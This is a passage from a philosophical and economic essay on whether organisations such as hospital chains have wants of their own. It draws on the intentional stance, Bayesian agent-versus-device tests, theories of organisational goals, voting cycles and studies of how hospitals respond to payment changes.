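The chain's staff might also be the ones controlling it. Björnsson and Hess reply that events in a person's brain shape her decisions outside her awareness, and we don't conclude from this that she has lost control. They think she keeps control because those events normally work in line with her commitments, and that the same is true of a corporation and its members. The comparison is imperfect because a manager, unlike a brain cell, may use the chain's procedures for her own purposes, such as advancing her career. The reply therefore holds only to the extent that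 the chain can keep its staff acting on its commitments rather than their own.

Hess allows that an organisation can lose this control. In her view, if someone forces a belief on a corporation against its existing commitments, the belief is not the corporation's own, and she compares this to brainwashing or hypnosis. She adds that new chief executives usually change things gradually and have to accommodate the commitments already in place. A small hospital company whose owner overrules the budget whenever he likes may well be a puppet. In *Macrocognition* (2014), the philosopher Bryce Huebner similarly warns against positing a collective mind when an organisation merely carries out the aims of a few powerful people.

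### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we decide whether something has beliefs and wants by asking how best to predict it. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we work out what it will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will do what its beliefs suggest will get it what it wants.

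The physical stance doesn't work for a hospital chain, since nobody can predict a budget by tracking molecules. The deflationary argument is in effect an argument for using the design stance, which means reading the chain's rules and expecting people to follow them. This works well for payroll, but less well when a rival opens a hospital across the road and the chain has no rule for how to respond. In that case, it is better to ask what the chain is trying to achieve and what it knows about the rival.

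Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws directly give the stone's path, whereas if we said the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why its path is parabolic. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it about as simply as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

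Their last example is a version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, that does not search ahead and only maps each board position to a move. A mechanical description of it would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict a great deal. So a system can follow fixed rules throughout and still be much easier to understand as an agent. This is a problem for the deflationary argument, because finding the rules behind a chain's behaviour does not show that describing it in terms of wants adds nothing.

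### What successful prediction proves

Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. Deborah Tollefsen applies this kind of view, called interpretivism, to organisations. On her view, if we can regularly make sense of what a company does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and wants, then it has them, and we don't need to find anything else inside it.

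Realists think that successfully interpreting something as an agent isn't enough to make it one. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but not the ability itself. For List, an agent must actually have states that represent its goals and the world. Huebner also looks inside organisations for representations that their parts produce, pass on and use.

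Realists and interpretivists would disagree about a hypothetical group of hospitals that has no margin target and no office that compares results. Each hospital picks its services more or less at random, and those that lose money go bankrupt. After twenty years, the surviving hospitals offer mostly profitable services, and an observer could predict a good deal by supposing that the group wants profit. A realist would find nothing inside the group that represents profit as a goal, and would conclude that it doesn't want profit. An interpretivist has to say that it does, for as long as the predictions succeed. But the predictions will probably fail once prices change, because the hospitals will keep offering the same services until the next bankruptcies, and an interpretivist can also treat that failure as evidence that the group doesn't want profit. The two views disagree less about real organisations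 when predictions are tested in more varied circumstances.

John Searle would not accept that an organization has mental states of its own. He distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which a thirsty person has, from "as if" intentionality, which we ascribe when we say that a dry lawn is thirsty. The statement about the lawn may be useful, but the lawn has no mental state. Searle believed in collective intentions, of the form "we intend", but he placed them in the minds of individuals.

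Velasquez applied the distinction to corporations. Fourie reports that he identified two ways to ascribe "as if" intentions to a group. We may describe the group by analogy with a person, or someone may declare that others are to treat it as though it had intentions, as legal systems often do. So when a court finds that a hospital company intended to defraud Medicare, it may be declaring how the law will treat the company, not reporting a discovery about a mind.

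List answers the "as if" objection by pointing out that we can describe the same system at several levels. Even if we had a complete description of the chemical signals in a voter's body, it could still be true that she chose a party because she liked its policies.

This argument works against someone who says that a hospital chain is *only* people following rules. It is weaker against Searle, who thought that people have real mental states because they are conscious. He could agree about the levels and still deny that anything conscious exists at the level of the chain. The functional definition of a want doesn't require consciousness. If Searle is right that a want does require it, the chain's target may still guide its decisions exactly as a realist says, but it would be wrong to call the target a mental state.

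### The parsimony objection

Robert Rupert raises a different objection, for instance in *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014). We already have to accept that individual people have minds. If their mental states, together with the memos and conversations between them, explain what the group does, then a careful scientist should not add mental states of the group, because they would make the theory bigger without explaining anything new.

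In *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), List gives a reply that depends on what we mean by a cause. He holds that a state causes an action if it makes the difference to whether the action happens. This requires two things to be true:

- If the state were absent and other things stayed the same, the action would not happen.
- If the state were present in slightly different circumstances, the action would still happen.

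The chain's intention to close the maternity unit was in its budget. If the budget had kept the unit open, the managers would not have cancelled the contracts. If the budget had stayed the same but two directors and half the finance staff had been different people, the unit would still have closed. The chain's intention therefore passes the test. If one director had opposed the budget, the other eight could still have passed it, so her support did not make the difference. The same may be true of everyone else taken individually. The exact combination of everyone's attitudes also fails the first condition if many other combinations would have produced the same budget.

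List concludes that a corporate intention is often a better candidate for the cause of a corporation's action than the attitudes of the individuals in it, even though people carry out every step. He accepts that for some purposes we have to look inside the corporation. When a patient sues a hospital company, we can treat the company as a single party that makes choices. But to find out how it came to ignore a warning, we have to study its people and offices, and may have to set the intentional stance aside for a while.

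His reply weakens Rupert's objection but doesn't refute it. It shows that we lose something if we cite only individuals' opinions about the closure. But Rupert could say that the budget is a document, that many people tend to obey such documents, and that none of this amounts to a mental state of the chain itself. A thermostat's setting also makes the difference to whether the heating comes on, and few of us think that is a good reason to attribute a mind to the thermostat. To get further, we need to know whether an organisation's behaviour is more flexible than a thermostat's.

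### Tests for a goal

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a useful definition from research on artificial agents by Kenton and colleagues, who informally count a system as an agent if it would behave differently on learning that its actions had different effects. A LessWrong discussion, *discovering agents*, quotes their example of a heater altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so it is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

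This helps show whose aim a rule serves. Suppose the state starts paying a large bonus to any chain that runs a maternity unit in a rural district, and head office records the bonus in its own accounts rather than the unit's. Closing the unit would now reduce the chain's margin, but the unit still shows a loss for three years running. If the finance staff keep listing such units for closure and nobody corrects them, the chain is behaving like the altered heater's thermostat, and the rule serves at best the aim of its retired author. If somebody notices and head office rewrites the rule, the chain has an aim to which the rule was only a means, and it is adapting its methods to that aim.

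We can also look at what an organisation does when something blocks its usual route. If the state forbids the closure, the chain might simply keep the unit open, or it might reduce the loss in another way, by moving births to a partner hospital or leaving posts vacant. An organisation that wants a margin still has a reason to look for alternatives, whereas one that only follows a rule has nothing to do once it can't apply the rule. HCA promised not to discontinue services at Mission Hospital, and if its critics are right, it protected its margin by cutting staff instead. But if HCA made similar cuts at hospitals where it had made no such promise, the cuts at Mission would look like ordinary company practice rather than a way around the contract.

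We can test whether the aim belongs to particular people by looking at what happens when staff change. If a hospital stopped timing discharges by Medicare's threshold as soon as one administrator left, the aim was probably hers. If the timing continued under several administrators, the hospital's procedures are a better explanation, but each new administrator might have had the same bonus and responded to it for personal reasons. The test is therefore more informative if the bonuses change too. The chain might also keep hiring people who care about margins. Björnsson and Hess note that corporations tend to hire people whose commitments roughly match the corporation's, and if the chain does this systematically, the hiring is part of how it maintains its aim.

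Finally, we can compare how similar organisations respond to the same incentive. If they all respond alike, the incentive and a very common aim may be enough to explain what they do. The long-term care hospitals responded differently, which suggests that something else varies between them. Björnsson and Hess describe one possible difference. Subordinates prepare the proposals that reach a board, and companies have different procedures and cultures for preparing them, so two boards in the same situation may choose from different lists. A board full of environmentalists might vote for a polluting plan because the cleaner one never reached it. But variation can also come from an organisation's owners or a forceful manager, so it shows that the outside incentive is not a full explanation without showing that the organisation's own wants explain the rest.

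None of these tests is decisive alone. Bacteria get around obstacles, and a hospital kitchen's tradition of serving fish on Fridays can continue after every cook has been replaced. But an organisation that kept finding new ways to reach the same result, under different managers and bonuses, would be much harder to describe without mentioning a goal.

### Comparing a device with an agent

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between the two kinds of description into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that its outputs serve. They treat these as two hypotheses about the same behaviour and give each an initial probability of one half.

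For the device hypothesis, an observer considers many possible rules and works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each. A weighted average of these results gives the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device. For the agent hypothesis, the observer does the same with possible goals. She works out which actions would best serve each goal, and allows that the agent will sometimes make mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

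P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the behaviour under the agent hypothesis and D is its probability under the device hypothesis.

The researchers tried this on a small triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. An agent could have any one balloon as its goal. The table gives the scores for four of the paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower score means a better fit.

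| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon by a detour, in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with 92 per cent probability |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means that the behaviour is about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. The detour shows that the method can recognise an inefficient agent. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent hypothesis did badly when it allowed only one fixed goal, scoring 92.14 against 64.49 for the device hypothesis. When the researchers allowed occasional changes of goal, its score improved to 30.30. A hospital chain that spends ten years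 expanding and then ten years paying off debt might likewise look like a poor agent to an observer who assumes that its goal never changed.

We can do a simple version of the calculation for the invented chain. Suppose that the state has forbidden it to close five loss-making units. Under the device hypothesis, the chain closes units when the rule says so and otherwise carries on as before, so the chance that it reduces the loss in some other way is only 10 per cent for each unit. Under the agent hypothesis, the chain wants a higher margin, and the chance is 70 per cent, since there won't always be another way. We then see it reduce the loss at the first four units and do nothing at the fifth. The probabilities, treating the units as independent, are:

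- Device: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00009
- Agent: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.07203

The evidence favours the agent hypothesis by about 800 to 1, so if we began with even odds, the probability that the chain is an agent is about 99.9 per cent. If the chain had reduced the loss at only one of the five units, the probability would be about 8 per cent. The numbers are made up, and real units in one chain are hardly independent, but the example shows that a new route is strong evidence of an agent because the device hypothesis makes it improbable.

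A sceptic can respond by adding a rule, such as "if closure is forbidden, leave vacant posts unfilled". The device hypothesis might then fit the observations as well as the agent hypothesis does. But Orseau and colleagues discuss a way of setting the starting probabilities that halves a rule's weight for every extra bit of information needed to state it. If the longer rulebook needs ten bits more than the goal, it starts with a disadvantage of about 1,000 to 1. Each new route that the chain finds would force the sceptic to add another rule, lowering the rulebook's starting probability further. She could avoid this with a single general rule, "if closure is forbidden, reduce the loss in whatever way is available", but that is hard to distinguish from saying that the chain wants to reduce the loss.

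A determined sceptic can still reject the calculation's result. A sufficiently general rulebook could include instructions for working out which actions serve a goal. It could then imitate any agent with a fixed extra penalty, which enough evidence would outweigh. Orseau and colleagues reduce this problem with starting probabilities that also penalise rules that take a long time to compute. They accept that the result is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows. If she has found the rule about vacant posts in the chain's manual, she should not treat that rule as a far-fetched addition. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference.

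The clustering of discharges at long-term care hospitals resembles a thermostat's behavior by this standard. The rule "discharge patients soon after the payment jumps" is about as short as the goal "get the most from Medicare for each stay", and it predicts much the same timing. So the clustering is good evidence that money influenced the discharges, but weak evidence that the hospitals were agents. Better evidence would come from what the same hospitals did when Medicare changed the formula in a way their existing rules didn't cover.

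An observer would still have to decide whose behaviour she was scoring. If the agent hypothesis explained a whole chain's behaviour better than the alternative did, it might do so by an even wider margin for the five executives at the top, and the aim could then be theirs rather than the chain's. Checking whether the aim persisted after the executives changed would help her tell the difference.

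## What it means for an organisation to want something

We need to know what it would mean for the chain to want something before we can ask whether an aim belongs to the chain or to its executives. People who say that a hospital chain wants something may be referring to its mission statement, its chief executive, its staff's wishes, its founders' purpose, or just the results of its actions. In the maternity case, all of these can differ from what the chain wants.

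Suppose the invented chain's mission statement promises "care close to home for every family". The closure breaks that promise for about 300 families a year. A stated goal can still have some influence, since recruiters quote it and campaigners may use it to embarrass the board. But the chain wants it only if it guides the chain's decisions, for example if planners must work out how far each family would travel and the board rejects closures that make the journey too long.

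Suppose also that the chief executive grew up in the town and would love to keep the unit. She could ask the board for an exception, but the directors judge her by the margin, so she lets the planning rule apply. A powerful executive can rewrite the chain's targets to match what she wants, but it becomes something the chain wants only once other people work to those targets.

What the chain wants isn't the sum of what its members want either. Most members with a view on the unit would have kept it, and giving stronger wishes more weight would probably shift the total further towards keeping it. Much of what the staff want also has nothing to do with the chain. A porter wants to get home by six, and a surgeon wants her daughter to pass an exam.

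Founders and the law give a hospital chain purposes that it ought to serve. If nuns founded its smallest hospital to deliver the babies of mill workers, and the hospital's charter still names that purpose, a court might rule against closing the maternity unit. That wouldn't show that the chain wanted to keep the unit, any more than a speed limit shows how fast a driver wants to go. The founders' purpose would be one of the chain's wants if the chain's own lawyers checked every proposed closure against the charter and stopped some.

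The closure also has effects that nobody aimed at, such as sending a rival hospital most of the births. The chain would have closed the unit even if the mothers had all gone somewhere else, so the rival's gain did not influence the decision. The British management theorist Stafford Beer often said that the purpose of a system is what it does. This is a useful reminder to look beyond mission statements, but taken literally, it would make helping the rival one of the chain's purposes.

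The margin did steer the chain, but "the chain wants profit" still means different things in the best-known accounts of organisational goals.

### Perrow's operative goals

In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), the sociologist Charles Perrow contrasted an organisation's official goals with its operative goals. Official goals are those stated in charters, annual reports and speeches. They are deliberately vague, and they leave open which methods staff should use and which goal comes first when two conflict. Operative goals are the ends that people pursue through the organisation's actual policies. Even a company whose official goal is profit has to choose between quick, risky profits and slow, steady ones, and its policies show which it has chosen.

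Perrow also had a theory of where operative goals come from, illustrated mainly with nonprofit general hospitals. Every organisation has to raise capital, win public acceptance, find skilled people and coordinate their work. The group that can handle the most critical of these tasks tends to gain power, and it shapes the operative goals to fit its training, career interests and own uses for the organisation. Trustees tend to be powerful in a hospital that depends on gifts and local goodwill, because they can supply both. Power moves to the doctors as medicine becomes more technical, and to the administrators as the hospital becomes harder to coordinate.

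Trustees, doctors and administrators might therefore treat the same maternity unit differently. Trustees might keep it open because the town's donors are fond of it. Doctors might close it because 300 births a year are too few to maintain their skills, and administrators might close it because it loses money.

For Perrow, "the chain wants profit" means that the chain's working policies serve profit, whatever its mission statement promises. We can check this by reading budgets and staffing plans, but we can't tell from the policies alone who wants the profit. If doctors have arranged a hospital's policies to fill their private practices, it seems more natural to say that the doctors want income and are using the hospital to get it. Perrow's theory also predicts that many operative goals will change when another group becomes dominant, which counts against treating them as the hospital's own.

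### Cyert and March's coalition

Classical economists treated a firm as a single actor that maximises profit. Richard Cyert and James March objected in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that individuals have goals but groups do not, according to the review *Organizational goals*. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things and bargain over what the firm will do. In a hospital chain, the coalition would also include doctors and insurers.

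Members bargain for policies as well as money. The obstetricians might agree to cover more nights if the chain promises them a new operating theatre. Budgets and job descriptions record these bargains, and the next round starts from them, so the firm's goals change more slowly than its members' moods.

The bargains don't have to be consistent. Cyert and March thought that firms manage the conflicts between them by giving each department its own targets, accepting results that are good enough, and attending to different goals at different times. In January, the chain's margin is below target, so managers freeze hiring. In April, inspectors complain that the wards are short of nurses, so managers bring in expensive temporary staff. By September, the margin is too low again. The chain is responding to one missed target after another, which would look like self-contradiction to an observer looking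 for a single goal.

On this account, the coalition agrees on a level of profit to demand and attends to profit mainly when results fall short. A chain that had reached its target would look less hard for savings. Taken strictly, Cyert and March's view also implies that the chain itself wants nothing, since only the coalition's members have goals. But their explanation relies on targets and budgets that continue to shape decisions after the bargaining has ended. List could count those as wants in the functional sense, in which case the disagreement would be partly about the word "goal".

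### Simon's sets of constraints

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that a decision in an organisation usually has to meet a whole set of requirements, and that if anything deserves to be called the goal, it is the set. We may call one requirement the goal and the rest constraints, but that can depend on which of them interests us.

Suppose each of the chain's twelve hospitals has a maternity unit, and any plan must keep at least eleven units open and earn a margin of at least 3 per cent. The chain has three plans to choose from, and a government grant may later raise its margin by two percentage points under every plan.

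| Plan | Maternity units open | Margin without the grant | Margin with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1% | 3% |
| B | 11 | 3% | 5% |
| C | 9 | 5% | 7% |

Without the grant, only plan B meets both requirements. A chain that wants the highest margin it can get with eleven units will choose B, and so will a chain that wants as many units as it can run on a 3 per cent margin. They make the same decision, although we would describe the first as wanting profit and the second as wanting to deliver babies. With the grant, the first chain stays with B and the second switches to A. A third chain, content with any plan that meets both requirements, might stay with B simply because it is already in place. Simon called this kind of choice "satisficing".

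Economists who study hospitals face the same ambiguity. Miller, Zeckhauser and Eggleston note that earlier research usually treats quality and financial returns as healthcare providers' main objectives, but sometimes treats one of them as a constraint.

Simon also separated the goals people use in their decisions from their personal motives. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), he compares administration to play-acting, where a good actor has to know and play the role. A ward manager may take the job for the salary, but when she draws up a rota, she works from the requirements of her post. Those requirements may not include profit, which affects her through a staffing budget that somebody else set with the margin in mind.

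For Simon, "the chain wants profit" is true if it means that profit is one of the requirements shaping the chain's decisions, often indirectly, but misleading if it means that everyone in the chain is trying to make as much money as possible. According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, businesses have to earn a certain level of profit, and beyond that level other goals take priority.

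### Three economic models of a hospital

In *Toward a Theory of Non-Profit Institutions*, Newhouse (1969) proposed that a nonprofit hospital pursues both the quantity and the quality of care. It pursues quantity because it receives gifts and tax privileges for serving the public. Its administrator also has a reason to pursue quality, since nobody can judge her by profit and her salary and promotion probably depend on the hospital's prestige. Doctors also want good facilities and an available bed when a patient needs one.

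Write N for the number of days of care the hospital provides and S for the standard of that care. The hospital chooses both in order to

maximise U(N, S), subject to R(N, S) − C(N, S) ≥ −D.

U measures how much the decision-maker values each combination of quantity and quality. R is the hospital's revenue, C is its cost, and D is the largest deficit that donors or the government will cover. If the hospital starts with a low standard of care, better equipment may attract so many patients that quantity and quality rise together. Further improvements eventually raise costs faster than they attract patients, so the hospital must give up some quantity for each gain in quality. It chooses the affordable combination that the decision-maker values most.

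Newhouse's hospital is as careful with money as a profit-seeking company, because each dollar it saves can buy more or better care. It might close the maternity unit because the money the unit loses could treat more patients elsewhere. So a chain could close the unit without wanting profit for its own sake. Newhouse expected his hospital to differ from a profit-seeking company in which services it offers. It may turn down a plainer service that would pay for itself, because it weighs quality as well as quantity.

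Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch, in *The Not-For-Profit Hospital as a Physicians' Cooperative* (1973), thought that the doctors run the hospital for their own income. Malani, Philipson and David (2003), in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*, explain the reasoning. Doctors know far more about medicine than anyone else in the hospital. An investor in a for-profit hospital has a reason to learn enough to challenge them, since she keeps whatever is left after costs. A nonprofit has no such investor, so the doctors can take control of its decisions. They then try to maximise

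income per doctor = (P × Q − K) / M,

where P is the full price of treating a patient, including the doctor's fee, Q is the number of patients, K is the cost of everything other than the doctors, and M is the number of doctors.

Suppose that three doctors would have $900,000 left to share after other costs ($300,000 each), four would have $1,280,000 ($320,000 each), and five would have $1,500,000 ($300,000 each). If the doctors control admission to the staff, they stop at four. A fifth would add $220,000 to the total, which might be more than she could earn elsewhere, but the other four would each lose $20,000.

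A hospital like this could report no profit and still make its doctors rich. The doctors might defend a maternity unit that loses money in the hospital's accounts, because mothers pay the obstetricians' fees separately. It would be wrong to say that the hospital wants profit, and the doctors' desire for income would explain more of what it does.

In *The Internal Organization of Hospitals* (1977), Jeffrey Harris argued that a hospital is two firms in one. The medical staff orders tests, beds and operating time for patients, and the administration supplies them. Each side has its own managers and aims. The doctors don't pay the administration for what they order, so price doesn't limit their requests. When beds or operating rooms run short, the two sides use queues, rules of thumb and bargaining, and the doctors press for more capacity.

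In the maternity case, the obstetricians might want an operating theatre and an anaesthetist ready all night, while the administrators want to stop paying for nights when no baby arrives. They could settle on closure though it was neither side's first choice. The administration might want a surplus, but it would be odd to say the whole hospital wants one when the doctors' orders work against it. A hospital divided this deeply may be closer to two agents than one.

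Malani and colleagues fit the main theories of nonprofits into a single formula. The person who owns or sponsors a hospital has a utility u(z, y, x, q), which depends on her consumption z, the quantity of care y, the inputs x, such as staff and equipment, and the quality of care q. If the hospital is for-profit, she can consume all the profit, so z equals the profit. If it is nonprofit, she can benefit from the profit only through perks, such as a nice office or a company car. In that case z equals d(profit), which is never greater than the profit because a perk is worth at most the cash it cost.

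This formula is convenient for comparing hospitals, but it treats a hospital's wants as those of one person. Malani and colleagues assume that whoever owns or sponsors the hospital also controls it. Newhouse wrote of the tastes of "the hospital decision-maker". He acknowledged that the administrator, trustees and doctors may value quantity and quality differently, but assumed that they reach some final resolution.

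### A budget that goes round in a circle

They may not be able to reach one. Suppose the chain has $10 million, enough for only one of three projects: a new surgical tower, higher wages for nurses, or a clinic in the town that lost its maternity unit. The finance staff, the doctors and the trustees each have one vote, and they rank the projects as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
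|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Tower | Wages | Clinic |
| Doctors | Wages | Clinic | Tower |
| Trustees | Clinic | Tower | Wages |

Finance and the trustees prefer the tower to higher wages. Finance and the doctors prefer higher wages to the clinic. A sensible person with both of these preferences would also prefer the tower to the clinic. But the doctors and the trustees prefer the clinic to the tower, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each group's own ranking is consistent. Unlike in the discursive dilemma, the groups need not disagree about any fact.

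The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If each of the three groups picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18. A cycle occurs only if the second and third groups have the two rotations of the first group's ranking, in either order, which is true of 6 × 2 = 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Real groups don't choose at random, so the true frequency could be much lower or higher.

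In a cycle, the order of voting determines the result. If the board first compares the tower with wages, the tower wins and then loses to the clinic. If it first compares wages with the clinic, wages win and then lose to the tower. A chair who understands this can get whichever option she prefers by keeping it for the last vote.

Circular preferences can also waste money. Suppose the chain plans to build the clinic, and switching to another project costs $100,000 in legal and design fees. Finance and the doctors will pay that to switch to higher wages. Finance and the trustees will then pay to switch to the tower, and the doctors and trustees will pay to switch back to the clinic. The chain is again planning the clinic, but it has spent $300,000 and has $9.7 million left. All three groups would have rejected this result at the beginning, yet a majority supported every step. Philosophers call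 such a series of trades a money pump, because repeating it could keep pumping money out of the chain.

A chain can protect itself fairly easily, for instance with a rule against reopening the budget until next year. The groups might also see where the switches are leading and refuse the first one. So the money pump shows what is wrong with acting on circular preferences, but an organisation that has them won't necessarily lose its money.

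A chain with circular majorities may still want some things. Before the board votes, there is no fact about which project the majority wants most, but the cycle affects only this choice. All three groups may prefer any of the projects to leaving the money in the bank, and all three may refuse to run a deficit.

After the vote, the chain may have a definite want even though the majorities are still circular. Suppose the clinic wins because the chair put it last. Managers buy land, and when the council refuses permission to build there, they look for another site. The chain now wants the clinic in the functional sense, although finance and the doctors would still rather raise wages. If the board changed its mind every few years, we could say that the chain had unstable wants. If it changed its mind every week, managers would never have time to act on a decision, and the chain would not want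 any particular project. An organisation with incoherent preferences can still want something, but only if a decision lasts long enough to steer what the organisation does.

Some organisations may benefit from being inconsistent. Brunsson (1986) describes organisations that make conflict part of their structure by recruiting people who openly reject other members' norms, values or views of the world. A hospital board with seats for doctors, insurers' representatives and local campaigners might rarely agree on priorities, but each group could see somebody defending its interests. If the board ranked its priorities clearly, the hospital might lose the support of the group whose concerns came last.

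### Final and instrumental wants

An organisation can want something for its own sake (a final want) or as a means to something else (an instrumental want). Newhouse's hospital wants money instrumentally, because money buys care. We can test which kind of want a hospital chain has by what it does when more money would no longer serve its supposed end. If it has all the reserves it could plausibly need and still cuts useful services to add to them, money has become something like a final want.

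An instrumental want can turn into a final one without anyone deciding it should. A hospital chain might adopt a margin target to pay for new equipment. Years later, its managers may know the target but not the reason for it, and reject new equipment to protect it.

Growth is harder to classify. A larger chain may get better prices from insurers and suppliers, which would help it whether it wanted profit or more patients. But growth may also help administrators, whose careers may depend on their hospital's prestige. Newhouse suggests that a hospital's size adds to its prestige, though probably less than its quality does. An administrator could therefore push for growth to get promoted, even if the chain gained little from it.

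Survival is useful for almost any aim. Harter (2014), in *Herbert Simon on organizational decision-making for long-term survival*, summarises lectures in which Simon compared organisations' struggle to survive with that of living things. An important difference is that organisations can consciously decide how to adapt and don't have to rely on trial and error. But the comparison doesn't show whether organisations want survival for its own sake.

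The American charity now called March of Dimes was founded in 1938 to fight polio. Once a vaccine was in use, the charity could have disbanded, but in 1958 it turned to birth defects and other childhood diseases. This looks like an organisation that wanted to survive more than it wanted any particular cure, but its staff may have wanted to keep their jobs, and its leaders may reasonably have thought that a charity with so many volunteers could do further good. It would be more convincing that the charity wanted survival for its own sake if it had kept going after its leaders agreed that it no longer did any good.

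### Goetz's suggestion about "me"

Phil Goetz gives a different account of where a firm's self-interest comes from in *The UFAI among us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly artificial intelligence".) He compares corporations to artificial intelligences with people as their components, and notes that corporations seem to value many of the things people value, including status, resources, independence and power. Commenters on the essay discuss whether corporations get these values from their employees.

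Goetz gives the example of Joe, who works for Apple and wants "me" to have more money. Apple tries to make money for itself, not for Joe. Goetz suggests that the firm acts as if it had taken over Joe's want with the word "me" left in place, so that "me" now refers to Apple. He infers that Joe isn't consciously directing the process, since Joe would have sent the money to himself.

Several replies offer simpler explanations. One is that executives' high pay shows that people like Joe do divert firms' money to themselves. Another is that "make money for Apple" means "make money for Apple's shareholders", who own the firm and may have bought shares to pay for their retirement. The shareholder explanation doesn't cover nonprofit hospital chains, which may also build up large reserves.

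Status, resources and power help an organisation achieve almost anything, so it could come to want them instrumentally, without inheriting anybody's self-interest. Hospitals founded by nuns give some support to this explanation. The nuns had taken vows of poverty, so they were not supposed to want personal wealth, yet some of the largest American hospital systems grew out of their work and hold substantial reserves. This evidence is not conclusive, because lay executives run many of these systems today and the systems may have inherited the want for wealth from them.

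Goetz also doesn't explain how Joe's want would become Apple's. If Apple pays Joe a bonus when profits rise, he can go on wanting money for himself and earn it by making money for Apple, without any change in what "me" means. Simon's work suggests that organisations also influence what their members want. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) quotes his definition of an organisation as something that supplies its members with goals and attitudes for their decisions. A manager who learns to ask "Can we afford this?" has adopted one of the firm's concerns.

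Goetz is still right that many of an organisation's wants seem to be about itself, and this matters even for a charitable hospital. Malani and colleagues point out that a truly altruistic hospital would not care whether it or a competitor treated a patient, as long as somebody did. Newhouse's formula includes only the care the hospital itself provides. His hospital therefore wants to help patients itself, which is not quite the same as wanting them to get help.

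The invented chain's actions after it closed the maternity unit could show which of these it wanted. If it wanted mothers to have good care nearby, it would have a reason to lend the empty rooms to any competent hospital willing to deliver babies there. If it wanted only to provide care itself, it might leave the rooms empty to keep a competitor out of the town.

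## What hospitals' behaviour shows about their wants

Governments often change the payments and rules that hospitals face, and one change can affect for-profit, nonprofit and public hospitals at the same time. Economists use these changes to infer what hospitals want. They predict what a hospital would do if it wanted to maximize profit, and what it would do if it wanted to treat more patients or help the poor. Then they check which prediction comes true.

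A test of what a hospital wants should use a change that comes from outside the hospital. If a hospital closes its addiction clinic in the year its profits fall, the fall in profits may have led to the closure, or a shrinking town may explain both. A new state law is more informative because it takes effect regardless of the hospital's plans. The supposed goals also have to predict different responses to the change. Medicare's payment jump for long-term care hospitals is a poor test of whether a hospital wanted money for its owners or for charity, because either goal gave it the same reason to keep patients until the payment rose.

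### A payment for treating the poor

In the early 1990s, California began making extra payments to hospitals where a large share of patients were poor. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Mark Duggan (2000) compared how the state's public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) explain in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* that he was weighing two reasons why nonprofits might behave differently from for-profit companies. Nonprofit managers may care more about patients, or they may have less use for profit because they can't keep it.

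Duggan found that for-profit and nonprofit private hospitals responded similarly to the new payments, which had made Medicaid patients profitable. Both took in more of these patients, many of them drawn away from public hospitals. Public hospitals were left with most of the uninsured.

The public hospitals hardly responded to the payments. When the state gave them more money, the local governments that owned them cut their subsidies by about the same amount, so a public hospital that attracted more Medicaid patients would have had no more money at the end of the year. Their weak response is therefore little evidence of what public hospitals want, or of how much they value money.

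The private nonprofits could keep the money, and they put much of it into financial assets. Duggan found no sign that the payments had improved the health of the poor. A hospital that wanted above all to help poor patients would presumably have spent more of the money on them.

Hospitals may save money without wanting it for its own sake. Gao, Liu and colleagues found that nonprofit hospitals hold larger cash reserves than for-profit ones and therefore keep up their spending on staff and equipment when credit is scarce. Some of California's nonprofits may have been saving for a bad year. The hospital in Newhouse's model, which wants money only to provide care, would also have pursued the payments. To tell these motives apart, we would need to know what the hospitals did with their savings later.

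Duggan's follow-up, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, found that nonprofits responded significantly more strongly to the payments in areas with many for-profit hospitals than in areas with few. Perhaps competition forced them to, as would fit Herpfer and colleagues' argument that nonprofits have to chase profitable opportunities to survive. Or perhaps for-profit companies and money-minded nonprofits both prefer to set up in the same prosperous suburbs. If competition is the explanation, a nonprofit's response to a payment partly reflects what nearby for-profit hospitals want, so it is an unreliable guide to what the nonprofit itself wants.

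### A bill that no service can reduce

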